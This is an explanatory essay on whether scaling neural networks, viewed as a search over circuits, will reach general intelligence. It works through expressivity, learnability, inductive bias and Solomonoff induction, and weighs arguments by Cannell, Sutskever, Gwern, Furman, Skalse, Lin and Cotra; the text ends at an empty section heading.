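# Is scaling up neural networks' search over circuits a route to general intelligence?

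## Circuits, architectures and what training searches for

Artificial neural networks underlie today's language models, image recognisers and game-playing programs. One can describe training such a network as a search through the circuits its design can express. Some researchers hold that a large enough network contains every circuit intelligence needs, and that training with more data and computing power will find them. Others reply that containing these circuits proves little, because whether training can find them with a feasible amount of data and computing power depends on the network's design and the training method. They add that general intelligence may need reasoning over a narrower, better chosen set of possibilities.

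### One small network

A circuit is a fixed wiring of simple operations that turns an input into an output. Computer chips use logic gates such as AND and OR as their operations. A neural network uses units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. The smallest useful example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and a single unit that outputs 1 if

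w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

and 0 otherwise. The adjustable numbers w₁, w₂ and b are the weights. The plan that stays put while the weights change (two inputs, one unit, these connections) is the architecture.

With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = −1.5, the unit outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. Raising b to −0.5 makes it compute OR. If w₂ is then set to 0, the unit copies x₁ and ignores x₂. Each setting of the weights is one circuit, and the functions these circuits compute make up the architecture's hypothesis class. Several settings can compute the same function. For example, doubling all three weights of the AND circuit still gives an AND circuit.

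Two inputs can take four combinations of values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions from them to a single bit. This unit can compute 14. The two it can't compute are XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the opposite of XOR. To compute XOR, the unit needs b ≤ 0 so that it outputs 0 when both inputs are 0. It also needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 so that it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Adding those two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the unit outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, where XOR is 0. No amount of training can make this unit compute XOR, but a bigger architecture can compute it with three units. One computes OR, another computes AND, and the third outputs 1 when the OR unit is on and the AND unit is off. This architecture has nine weights and can compute all 16 functions with suitable weights.

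Engineers train real networks by gradient descent rather than setting the weights by hand. The method measures the error on a set of examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts all the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error, and repeats. A hard jump from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow, so training replaces it with a smooth curve, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum. An output above one half counts as a 1.

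The single unit can learn AND from its four rows, starting with all its weights at 0. With the usual logarithmic error, summed over the rows, and a step size of 1, the first four updates take the weights (w₁, w₂, b) to (0, 0, −1), (0.46, 0.46, −1.08), (0.65, 0.65, −1.49) and (0.90, 0.90, −1.73). When the outputs are rounded to 0 or 1, the first three circuits output 0 on every row. The fourth computes AND, so the function changed in a single step even though the weights moved gradually.

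Jacob Cannell, who argues for the scaling side, makes this smoothness central to his account in *Magna Alta Doctrina* (2021). A wire in a logic circuit is either present or absent, he argues, but a network's connections are weighted, so training can move gradually from one circuit to another. The engineer supplies a rough plan and the data determine the rest. Introductions for lay readers use similar language. Cold Takes, in its *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"*, describes machine learning as "searching over computer programs". This picture is fair as long as one remembers that the size, the wiring plan and (for a single pass through the network) the running time are fixed before training starts. A weight of zero in effect removes a wire, so a large architecture contains many smaller circuits but none larger than itself.

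### Can it express the function, find it, and prefer it?

People who say that "the network contains the circuit" may mean any of three things, but the words imply only one of them.

Expressivity concerns whether some setting of the weights computes the function. The nine-weight network can express XOR, which the single unit cannot. Universal approximation theorems show that networks can approximate a broad class of functions, though the networks may have to be very large.

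Learnability concerns whether the training method arrives at such a setting from a feasible amount of data and compute. The nine-weight network can represent XOR, but gradient descent never learns it if every weight starts at zero, even with all four rows in the data. The two inner units start out identical and receive identical corrections at each step, so they stay identical and can do no more than a single unit. Engineers easily avoid this by starting from small random weights, which make the units different. This fix concerns the training method, so studying the hypothesis class would not have revealed it.

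Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner settle on one function when several fit the data equally well. Joar Skalse gives an example in the discussion under his essay *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023). A convolutional network, the classic architecture for images, applies the same small detector at every position in the picture. A fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, can express anything the convolutional one can if it is wide enough. Yet Skalse argues that in practice the two learn different internal representations, because nothing in the fully connected network's training pushes it towards the convolutional solution.

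### Why a learner must have a preference

One might hope that enough data would make inductive bias irrelevant. Counting shows why it rarely does. A function on n input bits has to give an output for each of 2ⁿ rows, and each output can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions. For three bits that means eight rows and 256 functions. Suppose the data cover six of the rows:

000 → 0, 001 → 1, 010 → 1, 011 → 0, 100 → 1, 101 → 0

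Each row in the data halves the number of functions still standing, and 256 halved six times is 4. These are the survivors:

| Rule | Output on 110 | Output on 111 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the number of 1s is odd (parity) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if exactly one bit is 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if the third bit differs from "first or second" | 1 | 0 |
| parity, except always 1 when the first two bits are both 1 | 1 | 1 |

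All four functions fit the data perfectly, and together they cover every possible pair of answers on the two missing rows. Any preference a learner has among these pairs comes from its bias. Skalse describes a learner without such a bias, a lookup table that stores its training examples and gives a uniform prediction for everything else, which here means even odds on both missing rows. The table reaches perfect accuracy only once the data cover every row. With 20 input bits there are 1,048,576 rows, so a million distinct examples would still leave 48,576 rows missing and 2^48,576 functions that fit.

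Architecture can introduce a bias. Suppose the three inputs have to share a single weight, so that the rest of the network receives only the number of 1s. Of the four candidate functions, only parity and "exactly one" depend on that number alone, so the other two are ruled out. Both remaining functions give 0 on 110, so the learner must answer 0 there without seeing any more data. But if the true rule was one of those ruled out, the learner is wrong on that row, and no amount of training can make it fully correct, because no setting of its weights fits all eight rows.

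The no-free-lunch theorem generalizes this trade-off. If every possible function is equally likely, every learning method has the same average accuracy on inputs outside its data. For yes-or-no outputs, that average is 50%. In the table, any pair of guesses gets both rows right under one rule, one row right under two rules, and neither row right under the remaining rule. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg (2026) draws the usual lesson that every learning algorithm has restrictive assumptions, which lead to success in some circumstances and failure in others. He adds that precise versions of the theorem depend on what counts as learning, and that sufficiently weak standards do allow a free lunch.

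The theorem applies equally to every rival method, so it does not count against neural networks in particular. Nor are the functions found in the world a random draw from the full list. Proponents of scaling accept that a learner needs a bias. In an earlier essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Cannell (2015) grants that learning is computationally hard and that any practical general learner depends on good priors, a prior being the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before it has any data. He claims that the right amount of prior information is "just a little", roughly what an engineer supplies by choosing an architecture and a handful of training settings. The disagreement is therefore over how much bias a learner needs, and of what kind.

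### Solomonoff induction

Both camps have an ideal in mind when they call a bias good. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. His learner predicts the next bit of a sequence by consulting every program that could have produced the bits so far. A program, unlike a circuit of fixed size, can loop and can go on producing output indefinitely. Fix a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and write |p| for the length of program p in bits. The weight of a sequence x is then

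M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x (leaving out any that merely extend a program already counted). The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 stands for x followed by a 1.

Suppose the data are 01 repeated fifty times. A short program prints 01 forever. Another prints it fifty times and then switches to zeros, which takes extra instructions. If those instructions take 20 bits, the second program gets about a millionth of the first program's weight. Both stay in the sum until the data contradict one of them. This weighting is a pure simplicity bias. Experiments are needed to determine how far trained networks have anything like it.

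On any sequence a computer can generate, the predictions of Solomonoff's method converge on the correct bits. Its loss at each step can be measured as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came next. If a computable predictor has weight 2^(−k) in the mixture, then over a sequence of any length Solomonoff's method loses at most k bits more than that predictor does.

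Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because computing its sum requires knowing what each program will eventually print, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing yet is slow or stuck in a loop. Cannell overstates the case in calling the method computable in theory. Sterkenburg shows, with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can converge on every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor and choosing as each next bit one to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never converges on it. This limit applies to every neural network of any size and to every program-search system.

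Capping the length and running time of the programs makes the sum finite, but computing it still takes a lot of work. There are 2^k strings of k bits, so the work of trying them all doubles with each extra bit. Cannell argues for deep learning on the grounds that a network avoids this work by evaluating a great many overlapping circuits at once, though he concedes that the result may be a "somewhat biased sampling of program space".

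How much that concession matters depends partly on how useful Solomonoff induction is as a standard, and Sterkenburg thinks it is of little use. Program length depends on the programming language. Of the four rules in the table, "exactly one bit is 1" is about the shortest in English. In a language whose basic operations are OR and XOR, parity and the third rule each take two operations, and "exactly one" takes more. Switching languages changes every program's length by a bounded amount, which stops mattering over a long enough sequence but can determine the answer when there are only six rows of data. Sterkenburg also argues that for any computable learner, one can pick a universal computer and a set of caps under which that learner counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. The construction is simple enough that it is hard to see how he could be wrong. If he is right, calling deep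 learning an approximation to Solomonoff induction is almost uninformative until somebody specifies the language. He would rather ask which bias a given learner has and what kind of data it suits.

### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

People in this debate do not always mean the same thing by "general intelligence". For Cannell, generality is a property of the learning process. His "universal learning machine" consists of a prior over programs, an initial goal and a general learning algorithm, and it acquires nearly all its abilities from experience. It becomes a visual system if trained on images, or a speech recogniser if trained on speech. On this view the human mind is general because the brain can learn almost anything. A person who has never learned to navigate by echoes is not evidence against this, since some blind people have learned to do it.

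Skalse sets a more demanding standard, though he presents his essay as a collection of arguments and not as his settled view. He is concerned with systems that could do original scientific research and form plans on their own. He looks for the ability to generalise from few examples to situations unlike any in the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution inputs. As a rough test, he says that a system understands a problem if it gives approximately the right output for any input, and has only memorised it if it does so just for inputs like those it was trained on.

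A network could meet the first standard and miss the second. If a network learned chess from a billion games and then driving from a billion miles of road, Cannell could fairly count it as a general learner, but Skalse would want to know how well it learns a third task from only twenty examples.

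## The case that scaled training will find the circuits it needs

People on the scaling side know that a network can contain a circuit that training never reaches, so they need an argument about the search as well as the space. Different proponents have supplied different parts of it. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Any computation that takes a feasible number of steps on inputs of a given size has a circuit of feasible size, and a large enough network contains that circuit.
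2. Gradient descent can search these circuits, and among those that fit the data it leans towards simple ones.
3. A bigger network gives the search more room. Larger and more varied data make memorising and superficial tricks fail, which leaves the circuits that capture the real pattern.
4. Doing well across such data takes general abilities, such as reasoning and learning new tasks. Training that keeps improving will therefore produce circuits for them.

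The weak form of the conclusion is that scale finds many useful circuits. The strong form adds that existing architectures are enough, without another major design idea. Proponents disagree mostly about this added claim.

### Circuits instead of programs

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its research director, argued for the first two premises in *OpenAI Meta-Learning and Self-Play*, a 2018 lecture at MIT. He claims that the shortest program that does very well on the data will generalise best, because it has extracted all the regularity there is. Nobody can search for that program, since a small change inside a loop can alter everything the program does. But backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradient descent's corrections, can find the best small circuit, which Sutskever calls the "miraculous fact on which the rest of AI stands". He likens a network with 50 layers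 to a parallel computer that gets 50 time steps. Even a few steps allow a lot of computation, since two hidden layers are enough to sort n numbers of n bits each.

The word "best" is too strong. Sutskever himself acknowledges that backpropagation can't always solve the problem, and that it is easy to design artificial data on which it fails. He thinks practical data are rarely like that, but this is an observation about the data people happen to care about, and no theorem proves it.

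Circuits should be easier to search than programs, partly because a circuit of fixed depth always finishes, so the endless loops that defeat Solomonoff induction never occur. *Magna Alta Doctrina* adds the smoothness of weighted connections and "deep factoring", Cannell's term for sharing parts among circuits. Solomonoff induction treats every program as a separate object, so if one program contains a good cat detector, the others must each build their own. In a layered network, one cat detector can feed every unit in the next layer.

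A layered network saves operations by computing each intermediate result once and reusing it. In a network with 10 layers of 1,024 units, where each unit reads two units from the layer below, the full formula for one top unit is a tree of 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 operations. Computing all 1,024 formulas separately would take 1,047,552 operations, while the network needs 10,240, a saving of about 100-fold. With 20 layers, the saving is about 52,000-fold.

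Cannell concludes that one can "search over an exponential slice of program/circuit space in polynomial time", but the calculation shows only that one pass can evaluate 1,024 long formulas with little computation if they share their parts. The formulas grow exponentially longer with depth, but the number of candidates doesn't grow exponentially. Efficient evaluation also doesn't guarantee that training will move towards the right candidates, and Cannell grants that deeper networks are harder to optimise.

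He has a reply to the worry that gradient descent's small steps will leave it stuck in a poor solution. He argues that a network exactly as big as the target circuit holds one candidate at a time and can easily get stuck. A network twice as wide can hold two variants of the candidate, and one many times wider than necessary can improve many variants at once, with shared parts, and needs only one to succeed. If this is right, size helps even where a small network could express the final answer, because the spare units are part of the search.

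### Where a preference for simple circuits might come from

Spare units also make room for more bad circuits that fit the data, so the argument depends heavily on the simplicity bias in the second premise. Cannell derives it by treating gradient descent as rough Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well the hypothesis predicts the data, and in logarithms the two terms add. Suppose that the errors and the prior on the weights both follow normal distributions, with the errors having a variance of 1. The log-probability of a weight setting w, given data pairs (x, y), is then

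log P(w | data) = −½ Σ (y − f_w(x))² − (λ/2) Σ w² + constant,

where f_w(x) is the network's output and λ sets how strongly the prior favours small weights. Training that minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights is climbing exactly this quantity. Training also starts from small weights and moves in small steps. Cannell argues that it therefore tries simple circuits first and reaches complicated ones, which lie farther out, only if the data pull it there.

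Cannell acknowledges that gradient descent only approximates full Bayesian inference, because it keeps a single value for each weight instead of a distribution over weights. Gradient descent also works reliably only if the weights and signals have similar scales. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a = 100 and then by b = 0.0001. The output's slope is 0.0001 with respect to a and 100 with respect to b, so a plain gradient step barely changes a and can shift b by a million times its own size. Engineers prevent this by normalising the signals inside the network, but Cannell admits that it is still very hard to predict which combinations of settings will train at all.

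*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern wrote in 2020 after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, gives another reason to expect a simplicity bias. He suggests that a big network works as an ensemble of very many small sub-models. Many of them overfit, but they average out, and the combined result leans towards simple solutions. He offers this as a guess about questions that researchers still debate heavily.

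Neither route shows that the preferred circuits correspond to short programs, which Sutskever's opening claim requires. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) makes the boldest case for a link. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the data, and the paper presents ordinary minimisation of the weights' size as "a very strong prior for algorithmic simplicity". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) accepts that small networks can directly encode small circuits, but leaves open whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods. Sterkenburg thinks that even a well-established simplicity bias would only begin to explain why networks generalise. The second premise therefore has serious support for some kind of simplicity bias, but much less for the universal kind the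 argument needs to work on any data.

### What scale and variety add

Gwern has the most developed account of the third premise. He writes that networks are "lazy", meaning that training finds memorised answers and surface cues first because they are the easiest to represent. For example, he estimates that a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general adding circuit would occupy, so on a small data set a stored table is the simpler solution. But a table of every sum of two numbers below a million has a trillion entries, while GPT-3 has only 175 billion weights. Given enough arithmetic in the data, an adding circuit becomes the simplest solution that predicts well. Without that much data, a simplicity bias would favour the table, so the second premise needs the third.

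He finds the same pattern in experiments on CoinRun, a video game that generates its own levels. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

Gwern measures a language model's progress in bits of error per character of text. An untrained model starts at 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies lowers the error to about 5, spelling and punctuation to between 3 and 4, and associations between words to just under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7. Most of what we would call understanding comes with the last small reductions in error. For example, always matching "he" or "she" to the right name, instead of guessing, lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character.

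This explains why so much scale might be necessary, but it also suggests ways the argument could fail, several of which Gwern lists. The world might not contain enough text for such faint signals to register. A network might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or it might need a different architecture to handle abstraction. Before 2020, Gwern found the argument "logically impeccable" but unconvincing. He changed his mind after GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. As far as Gwern knows, nobody had predicted quantitatively that this would happen at that size.

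There is a further puzzle about why getting better at predicting text, or anything else, should help with a different task. Sutskever took it up in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, which *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* transcribes. Let X be a large body of unlabelled data, Y the data for the task, and C(·) the length of a file after compression. A good compressor satisfies

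C(X and Y together) ≤ C(X) + C(Y),

and the difference between the two sides is the structure that X and Y share. If they share nothing, training on X won't help with Y. If they share a lot, a better compressor will exploit more of it, and every compressor is also a predictor. The ideal compressor would find the shortest program for the combined data, which no computer can do in general. Sutskever's proposal is that gradient descent in a large network amounts to a search over programs with limited memory and a limited number of steps, and that larger networks come closer to the ideal.

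Sutskever tested the idea on images in 2020, when OpenAI trained networks to predict pictures pixel by pixel, without labels. As the networks got better at predicting pixels, a simple classifier that read one of a network's internal layers got better at naming the object in the picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method came close to matching the best label-free methods of the day. Sutskever's theory predicts this trend, but the trend can't show that the network was approximating the shortest program, and he concedes that the theory still involves a lot of hand-waving.

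### From useful circuits to a general learner

Cannell supports the fourth premise with evidence from brains. In a 2015 essay, he argued that the brain is a universal learning machine, born with little more than its learning machinery and a small library of simple circuits. He contrasted this with the view that evolution built specialised modules for particular kinds of thinking. One of his main pieces of evidence is an experiment published in 2000, in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge detectors typical of visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than usual.

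If the same tissue can learn to see or to hear, an engineer may only need to copy the learning procedure. The experiment shows that this piece of cortex is flexible, but it can't show that gradient descent in an artificial network is as good a procedure as the one that evolved.

In a forum exchange after the release of GPT-4, Cannell went further and wrote that a properly scaled universal learner can learn anything, and could become a superintelligence with vast scaling. With unlimited data a lookup table can learn anything too, so the claim is interesting only if the necessary scale is feasible, which Cannell thinks it is. He estimates that language first appeared in humans when a brain's lifetime of learning reached about 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of training a large language model. He points out that AI systems began to match human performance once they had similar amounts of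 training compute, and that whales, elephants, primates and some birds all became clever along with large brains or many brain connections. These comparisons make it plausible that the necessary scale is feasible, but they can't isolate the effect of scale, because AI engineers were also improving their architectures and data as they increased the compute.

### Furman's hypothesis and its gaps

In 2026, the researcher Zach Furman restated much of this case as the hypothesis that deep learning works because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis. By this he means a search for simple algorithms, composed of smaller parts, that explain the data. He says the idea is old and that many people probably reached it independently. His contribution is to gather the evidence and work out what is missing.

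Furman's most direct evidence is that researchers have found recognisable algorithms inside trained networks, such as ones for modular addition and for recognising objects by their parts. He also points to a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who trained the same image network once on real labels and once on random ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly but generalised only from the real labels. The architecture and training method were the same both times, so the network's capacity can't explain the difference. Furman thinks the network generalised from the real labels because a short program fits them, whereas only something like a lookup table fits the random ones. But a much cruder learner, which gives each new image the label of the most similar stored image, would also fit both sets and generalise only from the real labels, without synthesising any program.

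Furman admits that nobody has yet defined what it means for a network to have learned a program. Two networks can give identical answers to every addition problem, one from a memorised table and the other by an algorithm, so the definition has to refer to the weights as well as the outputs. But weights vary continuously, so a network can change gradually from implementing program A to implementing program B, with no point that marks where A stops and B begins.

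The search is just as poorly understood. Even the most efficient known versions of Solomonoff induction take exponential time, so if gradient descent does something similar in a reasonable time, it must exploit a shortcut that nobody has yet identified. Furman guesses that simple programs lie on paths of decreasing loss toward more complex ones, which would let training build a solution in stages, but he calls this idea speculative and imprecise.

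He also concedes that clean examples of algorithms inside networks are rare and might be edge cases, but he suggests that the tools may be at fault. Someone who probed a games console's transistors one at a time would also see a mess, even though the console is running a program. That is a fair point, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because failing to find a clean algorithm doesn't count against it.

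### Who thinks scale is enough

Gwern stated the strong form of the scaling hypothesis in 2020. Once researchers have a scalable architecture, he wrote, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. He thought that even recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one step at a time, would probably have worked in place of GPT-3's transformer architecture, only less efficiently. As an outsider to both companies, he attributed this view to Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI, and a "weak scaling hypothesis" to DeepMind. The weak version accepts that scale finds useful circuits, but holds that general intelligence also requires researchers to find the right algorithms piece by piece, with the brain as a guide, and that each piece then improves with scale.

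Cannell holds the strong form of the claim about deep learning as a whole, but a weaker form about any one design. He insists that any practical general AI will have a foundation like deep learning's, and he dismisses talk of a rival paradigm. But he defines deep learning as efficient approximate Bayesian inference over circuits, with no particular architecture, and that definition is broad enough to include many inventions nobody has made yet. He also said that GPT-4 lacked planning components that all intelligent brains have. Furman's hypothesis requires only the weak form, because it is meant to explain why scaling has worked so far.

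Sutskever's view of scaling has changed. In the 2023 talk he said that inventing better architectures is hard because an old architecture can usually simulate a new one, with rare exceptions like the transformer, which improved greatly on recurrent networks by removing a memory bottleneck. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he didn't believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He was most troubled that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A few days later, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He has ideas about what it is but has declined to discuss them in public.

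## The case that what counts is which hypotheses can be reached

People who doubt that scale is enough have several separate reasons to think training may never reach the circuits intelligence needs. Skalse's essay *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* gathers many of them, and the comments under it include a good reply. Skalse thinks none of his arguments strongly refutes the scaling view, and he puts a decent probability on general AI arriving soon.

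### Why "eventually" needs a rate

Skalse attacks the following argument. A system that predicted the next word well enough could answer any question as well as a person, which takes general intelligence. Language models get steadily better at prediction as they grow, so a big enough one will be generally intelligent.

His lookup table meets the same conditions, he replies, since with enough data and storage it will also reach any accuracy one cares to name. Suppose there are K equally likely inputs and the table has stored n random examples. The share of inputs it has never seen is about

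e^(−n/K),

which falls smoothly towards zero. With 20-bit inputs, K is about a million, and the table needs 4.8 million examples to bring the unseen share down to 1%. With 40-bit inputs it needs 5 trillion, because each extra bit doubles the requirement. Smooth improvement with no ceiling is therefore compatible with a method that is useless in practice. The argument needs a further premise, that language models will get there with a feasible amount of data and compute. Skalse called this unclear, partly because developers were already close to training on all the text in existence.

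He is right about the logic. Gwern's argument from GPT-3 and Cannell's estimates of how much a brain computes in a lifetime are best read as attempts to supply the missing rate.

Skalse also doubts that early success predicts later success. Decision trees, which sort inputs with a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, can correctly label 45% of the small photographs in a standard collection, but he says there is no way to get them to 99%. Searching through possible moves, with some clever shortcuts, is enough to beat any human at chess but not at go. He compares the scaling argument to a plan to reach the moon by ladder, justified by the fact that a ladder's height grows in proportion to the material used. These examples show that a method can do well on one version of a problem and fail on the next. But they give no reason to think that networks in particular will fail, while the reason a ladder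 can't reach the moon is easy to explain.

### Does predicting text take reasoning?

Skalse points out that even GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, beat people at guessing the exact next word, which is a different measure from the bits per character that Gwern uses. Matching people at guessing the next word evidently isn't enough for human-level question answering. A defender of scaling can reply that much better prediction would be enough, or that a model near the limit of prediction would have to contain circuits for most of the tasks of intelligence, even if nobody could access them by prompting alone.

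A commenter defended the claim about circuits by arguing that text on the internet includes people reasoning, forming hypotheses and analysing experiments, so the simplest program that predicts the text plausibly does these things too. Skalse replied that people once wrongly thought superhuman chess would require humanlike strategy. He also argued that a language model almost certainly doesn't learn the simplest program, and might instead learn an enormous collection of shallow rules of thumb that together produce convincing text. He gives the example of a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, trained on the same text as GPT-3. It would probably produce impressive writing and keep improving with more data, but he thinks few people would expect it to become generally intelligent.

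The commenter did find that plausible, though less so than for neural networks, and asked why rules of thumb couldn't add up to intelligence. They also argued that crude statistics can't replace the underlying skill. Suppose a model sees the scrambled sum "= 32 44 +" and has to predict the missing number. The best guesses are 76, 12 and −12, and finding them takes addition and subtraction even though the word order is gone. The argument holds up well as long as there are too many sums to memorise. Skalse later called the argument from the gap between predicting words and being intelligent one of the weaker ones he knows.

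### Rules with variables

He finds another argument more persuasive, though its conclusion strikes him as suspiciously strong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor first made it about the human brain. People can think thoughts that are new to them, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. Anyone who can think of a blue block on a red block can also think of a red block on a blue one. Fodor explained both facts with what he called the language of thought: thoughts are built from reusable parts according to rules, as sentences are, so the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts. If intelligence needs such a structure and networks don't use one, networks should hit a limit somewhere.

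Skalse makes the same point by comparing programs with circuits. A program can contain the instruction "copy x to y", where x stands for anything. An ordinary fully connected network has no such variable, only connections from particular inputs, so it has to learn to copy each position separately and can fail on kinds of input missing from its training data. Skalse describes such a network as able to express the copying rule without understanding it.

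Another reader objected that continuous parts can clearly implement discrete symbols, since digital computers run on continuous electric currents. Skalse agreed that networks could represent such structures, but said the question is whether training finds them in a reasonable way. He expects gradient descent to favour map-like representations, in which similar things lie close together, over ones with a grammar.

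The first commenter thought that the data might force a model to learn structured representations, because predicting text very well could be impossible without them. Skalse's answer, which seems to me the best point in the exchange, is that a rule with variables is useful mainly because it extends to cases the learner hasn't seen. A network that learns the rule only after seeing examples of every case has lost that benefit. So a language model needs an inductive bias good enough to reach the rule early, and he isn't convinced that current models have one.

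He grants that attention, which a transformer uses to move information between positions in a text, brings networks much closer to reasoning with variables. So does chain of thought, where a model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before answering. The commenter counts chain of thought as a way for a network to run a program. Skalse's contrast between circuits and programs is therefore much weaker for current language models than for the older networks he mostly has in mind.

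### Would the same arguments rule out people?

The commenter's main objection was that most of these arguments, if they worked, would also show that people aren't generally intelligent. Brains are finite sets of neurons with connections of varying strength, which doesn't sound like a language of thought either. Skalse had noted that GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't solve a verbally described maze with about five states, and took this as a sign that it had memorised many chess positions instead of learning to search. The commenter replied that Skalse could presumably play chess but not fold a protein, even if someone described the rules to him. He would also struggle to navigate a ten-dimensional space, and by the same reasoning this would mean that he had only memorised tricks for navigating three dimensions. The commenter also answered the complaint that networks lose old knowledge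 when they train on new data by pointing out that people often forget things too.

Skalse answered that the brain gets its wiring differently, since it doesn't start as a blank slate and probably doesn't learn by gradient descent. The kind of system that neurons form depends on how they connect, which depends partly on the learning method. He compared this with an ordinary computer, which is strictly a finite-state machine but which we understand better as a machine for running programs. It could therefore be true both that part of the human brain has a built-in language of thought and that gradient descent is very unlikely to produce one.

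The commenter accepted that brains and networks might differ, and asked only whether the stated arguments gave any reason to think so. The objection succeeds against an argument from materials, such as "weights are continuous, so networks can't handle symbols", but has less force against an argument about gradient descent. Skalse admits that he doesn't know how the brain is organised or what learning procedure it uses, so he can't use the brain to show what gradient descent lacks. He needs evidence about what gradient descent does and doesn't learn. GPT-3's trouble with mazes was such evidence, but it concerned one model from 2020. Skalse himself thought it undecided whether language models mostly memorise or mostly understand. As evidence of understanding, he cited researchers' ability to edit a model so that it consistently placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

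### A space that contains intelligence and can be searched

The argument so far has assumed a fixed architecture, but engineers can also search for a better one, and that search raises the same problem. Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a network as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when someone could afford it. As a rough upper limit, the report also considered repeating the computation that evolution performed.

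Cotra had mentioned universal approximation in support of the idea that deep learning could scale that far. In a critical review of the report in 2022, Jennifer Lin, who posts as jylin04, denied that it was any evidence for this. If a plain feedforward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, is trained only on sums that come to less than 100, the correct hundreds digit is 0 in every example, so training pushes the unit for that digit towards 0. The network then gets 99 + 1 wrong, although some setting of its weights would add correctly.

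Lin went on to describe what feedforward networks do learn, drawing on a 400-page book by Roberts and colleagues that analyses very wide networks. In that theory, training amounts roughly to fitting

f(x) = c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + …,

where each φ is a feature, meaning some quantity computed from the input, and each c is an adjustable number. Choosing the c's is linear regression. Lin argued that this is a very limited kind of computation, because it has no memory in which to keep an intermediate result.

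The theory may understate what wide networks can do. A comment on a companion post by jylin04 objected that the book assumes a particular way of scaling the weights. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 essay, explains why that assumption matters. If a network with N hidden units multiplies their summed output by 1/√N, each weight moves by only about 1/√N during training. With a million units that is a thousandth, which is too little to change the features, so a very wide network reduces to regression on the features it had at the start. If the network multiplies by 1/N instead, individual weights can move by an amount that doesn't shrink as N grows, and the features change with them. For some years this alternative theory covered only networks with two layers, but the two-layer case is enough to show that width alone doesn't confine a network to fixed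 features.

Other readers complained that Lin had left out recurrent networks, which do have a memory. Lin agreed, and said the review had shown only that universal approximation isn't evidence that such networks can scale to general intelligence, and had never claimed that they can't.

Lin's other argument concerns the appeal to evolution, which holds that because evolution found an architecture capable of general intelligence, engineers with enough computing power could find one by the same sort of search. Lin argued that nobody knows how to specify the set of architectures to search. If the set is too narrow, it may leave out the one that works, and if it is too broad, no feasible search will find it. Another commenter on Cotra's work pointed out that searching over blueprints for brains is a different project from scaling up an existing algorithm. That commenter took the scaling claim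 to allow for tuning the training settings, but not for something on the order of inventing the transformer.

One reader replied that the whole disagreement depended on a prior about a "special sauce", some feature of the brain's design that is missing from current algorithms and that a search would probably miss even with 10⁴⁴ operations. Lin seemed to put the chance of this at about 50%. The reader thought that Cotra would give it 10%, and that even 5% was generous given the history of AI. Lin accepted this description and added that someone who believes in a large special sauce won't be persuaded by any calculation of how soon computers will match the brain, so its size could matter more to forecasts than everything else in the report.

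Events since then have counted against the higher estimate. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judges that Cotra's assumptions have held up in most of the places where people challenged them. Cotra's central forecast, the 2050s, now looks too late. Serious estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the people who give later dates tend to expect the current approach to fail. This is evidence against a large special sauce, but it can't rule out a small one, or one that engineers have already partly supplied.

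### How much is architecture?

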